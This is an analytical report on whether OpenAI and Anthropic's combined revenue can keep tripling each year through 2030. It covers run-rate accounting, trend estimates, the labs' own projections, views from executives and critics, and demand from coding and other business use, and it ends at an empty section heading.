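# Will frontier AI lab revenues keep tripling each year through 2030?

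## How fast lab revenue has grown, and what tripling to 2030 would mean

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest companies whose main business is selling people and businesses access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. As frontier labs, they train these models themselves, at great expense. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The two companies' combined revenue grew from about $2 billion a year at the start of 2024 to about $130 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, at least tripling every year. Whether that pace can last until 2030 matters well beyond the two companies, because both have signed contracts for computing power that they could pay for only with far larger revenues.

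### How the labs earn and count their revenue

Consumers and office workers mostly pay a fixed monthly subscription for a chatbot or a coding assistant. Companies that build the models into their own software pay by the token (roughly a short word) for the text going in and out. Many businesses buy this metered service through a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from metered use, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the prospectus Anthropic filed before its share sale, that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI began with consumers and has been moving toward business customers, who were on track to supply over half its revenue by the end of 2026,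 according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

Most revenue figures in the news are run rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale up the revenue of a recent short period to a full year. There is no standard method. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage from recent data.

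Anthropic has disclosed its formula, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, sets out from the November version of the prospectus:

run rate = 13 × (metered fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription fees of one month)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so each term covers about a year. A lab with $100 million of metered fees in four weeks and $20 million of monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $1.54 billion. In May, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had quoted the same formula from a Reuters Breakingviews column, so Anthropic does not seem to have changed its method as the share sale approached.

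Metered fees can jump or drop within weeks, and multiplying by 13 carries each swing into the annual figure. Anthropic cautions that no outside party has verified the internal data behind the figure and that actual revenue may differ materially, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The total can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its usage policies. Nolan reports that the company estimated such customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026.

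Booked revenue, which a company records for a completed period under accounting rules, is a more solid measure than run rate. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. For a company growing this fast, booked revenue and run rate can differ widely without any misreporting. Second-quarter revenue annualizes to about $46 billion, yet Anthropic was telling investors that its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* treated that gap as a reason to be cautious about the larger number. That was fair at the time, but booked revenue has so far supported the run rates. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion, which is roughly what a company with a $65 billion run rate in July should have recorded.

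Revenue figures also depend on how labs count sales made through cloud providers. On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. The difference came from accounting, and OpenAI's business had not shrunk. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense (gross booking). OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales (net booking). Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion was a gross figure, which sources told Mills was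 meant to give investors a like-for-like comparison with Anthropic.

The usual comparison of the two labs uses a gross figure for Anthropic and a net one for OpenAI. By that comparison, Anthropic was about $20 billion ahead at the end of September. On a gross basis, the two were almost level, with Anthropic at about $71 billion and OpenAI at nearly $70 billion.

### Three estimates of the trend

The research group Epoch AI collects reported revenue figures for AI companies and has estimated their growth rate three times. Its first analysis, from 2025, covered only OpenAI. Epoch took run rates from company statements and press reports, rated each one "Confident" or "Likely", and fitted two models, one with a constant annual growth factor and one in which the factor changes once. The second model scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and it placed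 the change at the end of 2023. Before then, in the months after ChatGPT took off, OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of 13.8 a year (90 percent interval 9.5 to 20). Afterwards it grew by a factor of 3.2 a year (3.0 to 3.4), from $2 billion to $13 billion by August 2025.

That trend held up well for a year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $21 billion. Extending growth of 3.2 times a year gives about $42 billion for August 2026, compared with OpenAI's actual $40 billion, and about $61 billion for the end of November, compared with about $50 billion.

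Early in 2026 Epoch AI added Anthropic to its analysis and estimated when it would overtake OpenAI. Epoch fitted a simple exponential to each company's run rates from the point where the company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate grew 3.4 times a year (3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's grew 10 times (8 to 12). On those trends, the two would cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90 percent interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch noted that the intervals reflect only statistical noise in the data, so they understate the real uncertainty about the future. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7 times a year since July 2025, which would delay the crossover to December. In its newsletter, Epoch called extrapolation an "aggressive" way to forecast revenue, since growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger and both labs were planning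 for less.

The crossover came sooner. In April, Anthropic announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, while OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. April is well within Epoch's interval, but that interval spans fourteen months, so the revenue levels are a better test of the forecast. It had both companies at about $43 billion in August, and OpenAI was close to that at $40 billion. Anthropic was already above $65 billion, about 50% more than the trend implied, and the suspected slowdown had not happened. Anthropic's own planners were further off than Epoch. They had projected growth of fourfold or less for all of 2026, and the company passed that mark by May.

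Accounting differences make even this result uncertain. In September, gross booking raised OpenAI's figure by about 40 percent. The same increase in April would put OpenAI at about $34 billion, still ahead of Anthropic. The right increase for April may have been smaller, since OpenAI's business sales have grown faster than the rest of its revenue. By August, Anthropic led under either accounting method.

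The third analysis, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), adds the two companies' revenues together. Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, and combining the two cancels out revenue from customers who switched between them. The analysis uses no fitted model and gives no intervals. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It therefore grew 3.1 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 3.5 times in about eight months of 2026, the last equivalent to 7.5 times a year. The total still mixes gross and net booking. You and Bye also noted a possible slowdown within 2026, as the total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. In their view, whether to read the surge as a passing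 effect of better coding agents or as something more lasting depends on how much of it comes from progress in the models and how much from diffusion, the spread of existing models to more users.

### The figures at the end of 2026

The table gives updated run rates for both companies. The early Anthropic figures come from its 2025 funding announcement, and several later ones come from statements that Willison (2026) collected. OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 is the combined total minus Anthropic's share.

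| Date | Anthropic (gross) | OpenAI (net) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | | $2 billion | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | $13 billion | Anthropic; Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | about $21 billion | Willison; You and Bye |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | | Willison |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | about $24 billion | Neowin |
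| May 2026 | over $47 billion | | Willison |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | over $65 billion | $40 billion | Axios |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion | Ehsan; Forlini |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | | Ehsan |
| End of November 2026 | | about $50 billion | Forlini |

OpenAI's run rate did not change between the end of September and the end of November, after a cool reception for its GPT-6.2 model. Anthropic's kept rising, but its measured growth rate depends almost entirely on which months are used. Tripling in a year requires growth of about 9.6 percent a month. From the end of July to the end of September, Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion. Six two-month periods at that pace would multiply it by (71/65)⁶, or about 1.7, in a year, which is well short of tripling. In October alone it rose from $71 billion to $81 billion,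 and twelve months at that pace would multiply it by (81/71)¹², or about 4.9, which is well above tripling.

The two rates depend heavily on the September figure, which is the least certain of the three because Ehsan calculated it himself and Anthropic did not publish it. If it had been $73 billion, the rates would have been 2.0 and 3.5. Measuring over the three months together avoids this problem. Anthropic's figure rose from $65 billion to $81 billion, a rate of about 2.4 times a year. The combined total for the two labs rose from $105 billion in August to about $131 billion at the end of October, at about the same rate, which is very fast by ordinary standards but less than tripling.

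Growth looks faster in booked revenue. Anthropic's third quarter was 47 percent above its second, a pace of about 4.6 times a year, but much of that reflects the jump in usage between April and July. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) used an early estimate of 45 percent and called this "not good growth" for a company whose revenue had risen by more than 140 percent in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to rivals', mentioned claims that summer depresses usage, and expected a recovery in the fourth quarter. October fits that expectation, though Anthropic says in its filing that holidays can swing the figure. It also warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

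None of this casts doubt on the growth recorded in 2026. The combined run rate started the year at $30 billion and had more than quadrupled by the end of October.

### The arithmetic to 2030

The table starts from a combined run rate of $130 billion at the end of 2026, which leaves out any growth at Anthropic in the last two months of the year, and projects it along two paths. In the first, revenue triples every year. In the second, growth slows in the way You and Bye describe as natural for a maturing industry, and revenue multiplies by 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 in successive years.

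| End of year | Tripling every year | Fading growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $390 billion | $390 billion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $780 billion |
| 2029 | $3.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $10.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The paths are identical through 2027, so another year of tripling would not show which one revenue is following, but by 2030 they differ by a factor of seven. Small differences in the yearly growth factor also compound. If the late-2026 factor of 2.4 held for four years, total revenue would reach about $4.3 trillion, less than half of what tripling gives. Accounting matters much less, since reporting both labs' revenue gross would raise the starting point to about $150 billion and the tripling path to about $12 trillion.

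These figures are year-end run rates, and the revenue booked during each year would be lower. If revenue grows steadily by a factor g over a year, the revenue booked is the year-end run rate times (1 − 1/g)/ln g. For g = 3 that multiplier is 0.61, so a run rate of $10.5 trillion at the end of 2030 would mean about $6.4 trillion booked that year. On the fading path, booked revenue would be about $1.3 trillion.

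Amazon and Walmart, the largest companies in the world by sales, each took in roughly $700 billion in 2025. On either path, the two labs' combined revenue would pass $700 billion by the end of 2028. By 2030, the fading path would give each lab about as much revenue as Amazon has now, if they split the total evenly. The tripling path would bring their combined revenue to fifteen times Amazon's current level.

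The comparison with world output depends on how output is measured. In August, You and Bye put the whole generative AI market, then approaching $200 billion a year, at around one-thousandth of the world economy, which implies a total near $200 trillion. That is about right after adjusting for differences in local prices, but at market exchange rates the total is somewhat over $110 trillion. Revenue of $10.5 trillion would equal about 5 percent of the larger total or 9 percent of the smaller, and $1.5 trillion would equal roughly 1 percent of either. These percentages show only rough scale, because output statistics count the value each firm adds, whereas a lab's revenue includes money it passes on to chip makers, power companies and cloud partners.

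Tripling could not go on for long after 2030. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling each year from its August 2026 level, You and Bye calculate, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years. They argue that within those six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, and they do not present continued tripling over that period as a reasonable forecast.

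## What the labs, Microsoft, forecasters and critics expect

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has told investors to expect revenue to triple each year until 2030. OpenAI's projections imply that its revenue will roughly double each year. The Information reported in November 2025 that Anthropic was projecting up to $70 billion for 2028, which also fell short of tripling. Anthropic's run rate passed $70 billion in September 2026, so a lab's revenue can grow faster than it forecasts.

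### Amodei's case for trillions

Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this growth could not go on forever, because "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Growth has hardly slowed over the year as a whole, with the run rate at the end of October about nine times its level at the end of 2025, although most of the increase came before August.

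Amodei argues that AI models are improving quickly and that the economy is adopting them quickly too, but with a delay. A single developer, for example, can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, at once. A large company has to take it through legal, security and compliance checks, persuade its managers to pay, and plan the introduction for thousands of developers. Large companies were adopting it faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months later than start-ups. Amodei expects far stronger AI to spread in the same way. He thinks revenue from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" might grow three- to tenfold a year even after reaching hundreds of billions, which no company has ever achieved, but that the technology would still take time to spread through the economy.

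He was 90 percent confident that AI would reach that level within ten years, and his hunch was that it would take one to three. In the slowest case he found plausible, industry revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the "country of geniuses" would arrive that year, and revenue would reach the trillions by 2030, though he suspected it would happen sooner.

Revenue could reach the trillions before 2030 without tripling every year. If "trillions" means $2 trillion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic could reach that together by the end of 2029 by multiplying their combined revenue by about 2.5 each year, close to their pace in late 2026. The whole generative AI market, which You and Bye put at nearly $200 billion in August, would only have to double each year.

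Amodei's slow case, which puts industry revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028, is hard to test early. The two labs' revenue was already at about $130 billion in late 2026, so the industry would still be in that range after two years of weak growth. For the slow case to hold, revenue would then have to nearly triple in each of the next two years. A poor 2027 would count against revenue tripling each year to 2030, but Amodei could say without contradicting himself that the technology was still coming.

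Patel objected that people blame slow diffusion for what is really the models' inability to do the work. If AI could do people's jobs, it should spread more easily than new employees do, because it can read a company's files in minutes, and a buyer who has vetted one copy can add as many more as it wants without the risk that comes with each human hire. Yet companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. Amodei replied that coding agents pick up from reading a company's code what a new programmer needs months to learn, and that existing methods would produce trillions in revenue even if models never learned on the job. His reply is convincing for programming, but as Patel pointed out, a codebase is a written record of the work, and few other occupations have one.

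Amodei has an obvious interest in high expectations, but he told Patel that Anthropic had bought only enough computing power for strong growth, not for another tenfold year, because overestimating revenue could bankrupt it. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply, which matches what he said in February. The warning is weak evidence of what the company privately expects, since companies selling shares include such warnings for legal protection and, as Mowshowitz notes, much of a prospectus is boilerplate. Anthropic's near-term guidance is more informative, and it has been too low. The company told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), but the actual run rate exceeded $65 billion.

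In the same interview, Amodei explained how such errors affect profits. A lab has to order computing power a year or two before it knows how much customers will want. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to serve customers who pay $150 billion and half for research, and makes $50 billion. If demand is lower, more of the computing power goes to research and the lab loses money. A profit therefore tends to mean that the lab underestimated demand. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, and Amodei allowed that they could come in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. That seems to have happened, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore. On Amodei's model, this could mean that OpenAI overestimated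 demand or chose to spend more of its computing power on research.

### OpenAI's successive projections

OpenAI's forecasts have reached the public through leaks to the press. In April 2025 The Information reported a forecast that revenue would rise from under $4 billion in 2024 to $129 billion in 2029. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called that forecast "fantasy". In February 2026 CNBC reported a projection of more than $280 billion for 2030. In September the Financial Times obtained a newer presentation, which gives $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). The latest figure, from dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), is a target of $105 billion for 2027.

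| Reported | Projected revenue | Starting point | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $129 billion in 2029 | under $4 billion in 2024 | about 2.0 times |
| February 2026 | over $280 billion in 2030 | $13 billion in 2025 | about 1.8 times |
| September 2026 | $350 billion in 2030 | $36 billion in 2026 | about 1.8 times |
| December 2026 | $105 billion in 2027 | $36 billion in 2026 | about 2.9 times |

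OpenAI has kept raising its revenue projections, but none of them has revenue tripling every year to 2030. Tripling every year from $36 billion would give $2.9 trillion in 2030, about eight times the company's own projection. Only the 2027 target comes close to tripling.

The September presentation also suggests that OpenAI expects its growth to slow. 鲍 reports total revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030. Growing at a constant rate from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 would produce only $760 billion, so growth in the plan must be faster in the early years. The total would fit if revenue reached about $90 billion in 2027 and was then multiplied by 1.6 each year. If OpenAI still expects $350 billion in 2030, its new target of $105 billion for 2027 means revenue would be multiplied by about 1.5 each year after that.

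OpenAI's leaders have made similar claims in public. On an investors' podcast in autumn 2025, the fund manager Brad Gerstner suggested that OpenAI might reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028 or 2029, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, answered, "How about '27?" Altman wrote on X that November that he expected revenue to grow to hundreds of billions by 2030. In January 2026 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that annualized revenue had roughly tripled each year since 2023, in step with the company's computing power, and that more computing power would have brought faster growth. Friar came closer than any other OpenAI leader to endorsing a tripling trend, but she was describing past years and did not forecast that tripling would continue through 2030.

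The $105 billion target looks harder to reach after the autumn. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026. It ended November at about $50 billion, which Forlini reports was some 20 percent below internal expectations. If OpenAI started 2027 at $70 billion and grew steadily, it could book $105 billion that year by increasing its run rate 2.15 times. From $50 billion, the run rate would have to grow about 3.8 times, to near $190 billion by the end of the year. The target is easier to reach if it counts cloud sales gross, since OpenAI's gross run rate was already near $70 billion in September.

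EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls the figures unverified. According to Forlini, OpenAI responded to reports of the slowdown by saying that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Total revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters before it went flat, so a single strong or flat quarter is weak evidence about growth over the next year.

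### Nadella's test

Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, sells computing power to both labs and competes with them for customers. In February 2025 he told Patel, in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, that he had no interest in a company declaring that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. His benchmark was 10 percent annual growth in the world economy. He expected the industries that use AI to gain the most, and said he watched revenue from customers to judge how much to build, because supply and demand eventually have to match.

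World output has been growing at about 3 percent a year, so AI is far from passing this test. The labs could still earn large revenues. Patel estimated that growth of 10 percent would mean about $10 trillion of extra output each year. If the labs tripled their revenue every year to 2030, they would add $7 trillion in the final year alone. Without something like Nadella's boom, customers would probably have to take most of that money from existing spending such as wages. On the fading path, the labs would add only about $300 billion in 2030, which an economy growing at its usual rate could supply.

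Patel interviewed Nadella again in November 2025 for *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, this time with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Asked whether he believed the labs' projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2027 or 2028, Nadella answered that an independent lab has to "put some numbers out there" to raise money and pay its computing bills. He did not say the numbers were wrong, and he added that both labs had performed and that Microsoft had a great deal of business with them. He was right about the incentive, but it has not made the projections too high so far. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion within a year, and OpenAI now aims to pass $100 billion in 2027.

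Nadella has deeper doubts about the labs' long-term position. A model needs software around it, called scaffolding, that supplies tools, instructions and a customer's data. Whoever owns the scaffolding can switch models. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has a setting that picks a model for each task, and Nadella said that if a lab charged too much, he would replace its model. He also expects there will always be a fairly capable open-source model, which limits what anyone can charge. A lab that made a breakthrough could then be "one copy away" from seeing it become a commodity, while the profit went to companies with the data and the products. He granted that the argument fails if one model gets far ahead of all the others.

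Dylan Patel answered that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from well below 40 percent to above 60 percent during 2025, even as Chinese open-source models multiplied. He added that over about the same period, the market for coding assistants had grown tenfold to a run rate of $5–6 billion, while Microsoft's share had fallen from nearly all of it to less than a quarter. Microsoft lost that share to newer products, including the labs' own, even though it owned the scaffolding. Nadella replied that a smaller share of a much bigger market could still be a good business.

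So far, 2026 has gone better for the labs than his argument suggests. Still, cloud companies keep part of the money from many of Anthropic's sales, and according to 鲍, OpenAI has cut prices sharply to win business customers. Nadella could also be right about AI as a whole even if the labs miss their targets, because AI use might triple every year while prices fall nearly as fast. At Davos in January 2026, he said it would be a sign of a bubble if only technology companies were benefiting.

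### Revenue as evidence about AI timelines

AI safety researchers follow revenue because it may indicate how soon very powerful AI will arrive. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain. The lab's revenue roughly triples each year and passes $100 billion in 2027, which helps make its enormous spending on computing believable. In the story, AI takes over the lab's programming early in 2027 and surpasses humans at everything by the end of the year.

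The scenario's revenue figure has held up well. OpenAI's target for 2027 is almost the same, and Anthropic may reach that level before OpenAI does. This somewhat supports the assumption that a lab could pay for so much computing power. It gives much less support to the dates for superhuman AI, because a lab can earn $100 billion from tools that still need people to direct them.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a more formal model at the end of 2025. It simulates how quickly AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The first major milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a lab's entire programming staff. Later milestones depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Progress in the model comes from human and AI labor and from computing power for experiments and training. Revenue is not an input, but a lab with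 more sales can buy more computing power. If revenue stalled and investors lost patience, computing power would grow more slowly and the milestones would come later.

Anthropic's strategy relies on this loop. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The speedup was still small at the start of 2026. Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier.

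Revenue has an advantage over test scores as a measure of progress. A lab can train a model to do well on a test, whereas a company that pays for millions of tokens every month presumably benefits from them. But buyers may pay for a benefit they only think they are getting. Patel mentioned a study of earlier, much weaker AI tools in which experienced programmers felt more productive but got about 20 percent less done.

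Revenue is also a weak guide to capability, even on Amodei's account. He thought trillions in revenue might arrive a year or two after the "country of geniuses", and five years after at most. Slow revenue growth is therefore poor evidence that powerful AI is far off. He also thought existing methods could bring in trillions without models that learn on the job. If he is right, fast growth is poor evidence that AI can replace most workers.

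The labs' current revenue of $130 billion is about a quarter of one percent of the $50 trillion that the world pays in wages, which is compatible with almost any view of AI timelines. Revenue of $1.5 trillion would equal 3 percent of wages, and $10.5 trillion would equal about a fifth. It is hard to imagine customers paying that last amount for anything short of AI that does a large part of human workers' jobs, so a forecast of tripling until 2030 is in effect a forecast of such AI by then.

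### Zitron and Marcus

Ed Zitron, a publicist who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, argues that generative AI is a bad business that growth will not fix. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, but every AI answer uses expensive computing power, so costs rise with use. Most people who use chatbots do not pay. Businesses cannot trust the output without checking it, which reduces the savings, and the competing models are so alike that no lab can charge much more than the rest. The cost problem is real, and people who disagree with Zitron about AI accept it. Dylan Patel told Nadella that the cost of supplying AI "completely breaks" the way software companies have made money.

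Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that language models reproduce statistical patterns without a dependable understanding of the world, so they will keep producing false information however large they get. He thinks customers will try them, find them unreliable and limit their spending. Marcus also expected price wars and thin profits because every lab builds its models in much the same way.

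Marcus and Zitron have both made claims that can be checked. In August 2023 Marcus wrote that generative AI was rumored to earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it would be very speculative to assume it could grow a thousandfold. Revenue has since grown more than a hundredfold. A year later he wrote that the bubble would collapse within days or weeks. The two labs' combined revenue has increased at least twentyfold since then. In April 2025 Zitron attacked OpenAI's forecast of $129 billion in revenue for 2029. In a passage that Battelle quotes, he complained that The Information had accepted claims that "make absolutely no sense". Steady growth toward that forecast would have put OpenAI's revenue at about $16 billion in 2026, but the company expects $36 billion. Even if revenue didn't grow from its November run rate and came to only $50 billion in 2027, OpenAI could still reach $129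 billion in 2029 by growing 1.6-fold a year.

The two critics have been badly wrong about revenue but more accurate about costs and competition. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it expects to take in. Several companies now sell strong models, and prices have fallen, much as Marcus predicted. Anthropic is the main counterexample. Mowshowitz cites figures that put its adjusted operating margin at 11 percent in the third quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can sell this technology for more than it costs to provide.

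The autumn slowdown at OpenAI is the best revenue evidence the critics have had. According to Landymore, people inside the company told reporters that customers had not increased their spending, which is what we would expect if customers were unwilling to pay more. But according to the same reports, the weak reception of GPT-6.2 was to blame, and Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October while OpenAI's stayed flat. Customers evidently see differences between models and spend accordingly. That makes any one lab's revenue less secure, as Zitron and Marcus would expect, but the slowdown does not yet show that customers as a group have reached the limit of what they will pay.

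## Whether demand will keep growing or saturate

### Progress, diffusion and stacked S-curves

How long the labs' revenue can keep growing this fast depends on how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion. You and Bye expect growth from diffusion to slow sharply after a few years, while growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving.

Sales of a new product usually follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as the market fills up. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, a product that has reached half its eventual sales grows at half its original percentage rate. If a new product takes off before the last one levels off, total revenue can keep climbing steeply even though each product's sales eventually flatten.

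You and Bye describe two such steps. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was still a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents started the second step at the end of 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The next might come from agents that can handle large projects or most office work.

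To keep tripling, the labs' revenue must rise each year by twice the previous year's total, and four years of tripling means 81-fold growth. Wider adoption of existing models alone would not get close. You and Bye suppose that the two labs' revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and that AI progress then stops. They would still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, but that is roughly threefold growth over an unknown number of years. Nearly all of the 81-fold growth would have to come from models that can do things current ones can't.

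### Coding

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market estimate from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts annual business spending on AI coding products at $34 billion. The labs' own coding agents account for $24 billion of that, up from $1 billion a year earlier. That $24 billion is about a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of roughly $121 billion at the end of September. Coding's true share is probably much higher, since programmers also buy tokens directly and independent coding products buy them from the labs. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and expense software, can sort some of its customers' AI spending by department. Its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams made 72 percent of that spending in October.

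Spending surged after late 2025 because the models had become good enough to work through long tasks. A coding agent reads the program, edits it, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Every step consumes tokens, so a company's bill depends on how much work it gives the agent, and one programmer can run up a large bill. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, agent traffic tripled in the week after Opus 4.5 came out, according to Menlo Ventures. It overtook human traffic in February and has since grown 37-fold.

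The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, calculates that quarterly growth in Anthropic's booked revenue jumped from 48 percent to 132 percent after the release. The surge lasted only two quarters. Growth was 144 percent in the second, then fell to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as before the release. Even that pace was faster than tripling each year, so demand for coding agents had not saturated by September.

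Whether these customers will stay is harder to judge. Businesses paying for metered use supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying $100,000 or more a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September. These customers supplied $26.1 billion of the last twelve months' revenue (Sacra, *Anthropic*), or about $2.2 million each.

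Sacra also gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900 percent. By the usual definition, this means customers from a year earlier, including any who have since left, now spend nine times as much as they did then. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold over the same year, so existing customers buying more would explain most of the increase. This is good evidence that AI is useful to them, but weaker evidence that they will stay with Anthropic, because a company can spend nine times as much on Claude and still move to a rival next month. Anthropic's signed contracts for future revenue came to $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it sells in a quarter.

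Kharazian says in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move between providers when a new model appears. Engineering teams in Ramp's data were still using more AI in October, but they were spending less than at their summer peak.

### Business use outside coding

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from 20% to 90%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of these estimates.

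| Source | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten report regular use in at least one business function |
| Ramp | Customers among more than 85,000 US businesses, September 2026 | 55.9 percent paid for an AI product that month |
| US Census Bureau | Nationally representative survey of US businesses, period ending May 3, 2026 | 19.8 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks |

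The Census figure is the best guide to how far AI could still spread, since it covers ordinary small firms. It showed that four in five American businesses had not yet started using AI. But a new user brings in little money. In October the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, according to Kharazian, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $10,200. That top 1 percent, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, accounts for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs need ordinary firms to start spending like these companies, and few have. The median firm's spending rose by 93 cents in October, a pace that would double it in a year.

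Customer service is the most promising new use. Its share of the spending that Ramp can classify rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian doubts that it can match coding, partly because a support chatbot can run on cheap, fast models. Customer service is also too new a use for anyone to know whether buyers will keep paying. Benaich notes that 37 percent of respondents in McKinsey's survey credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit, so many businesses that use it regularly have yet to see a financial reason to buy much more.

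### OpenAI's flat autumn

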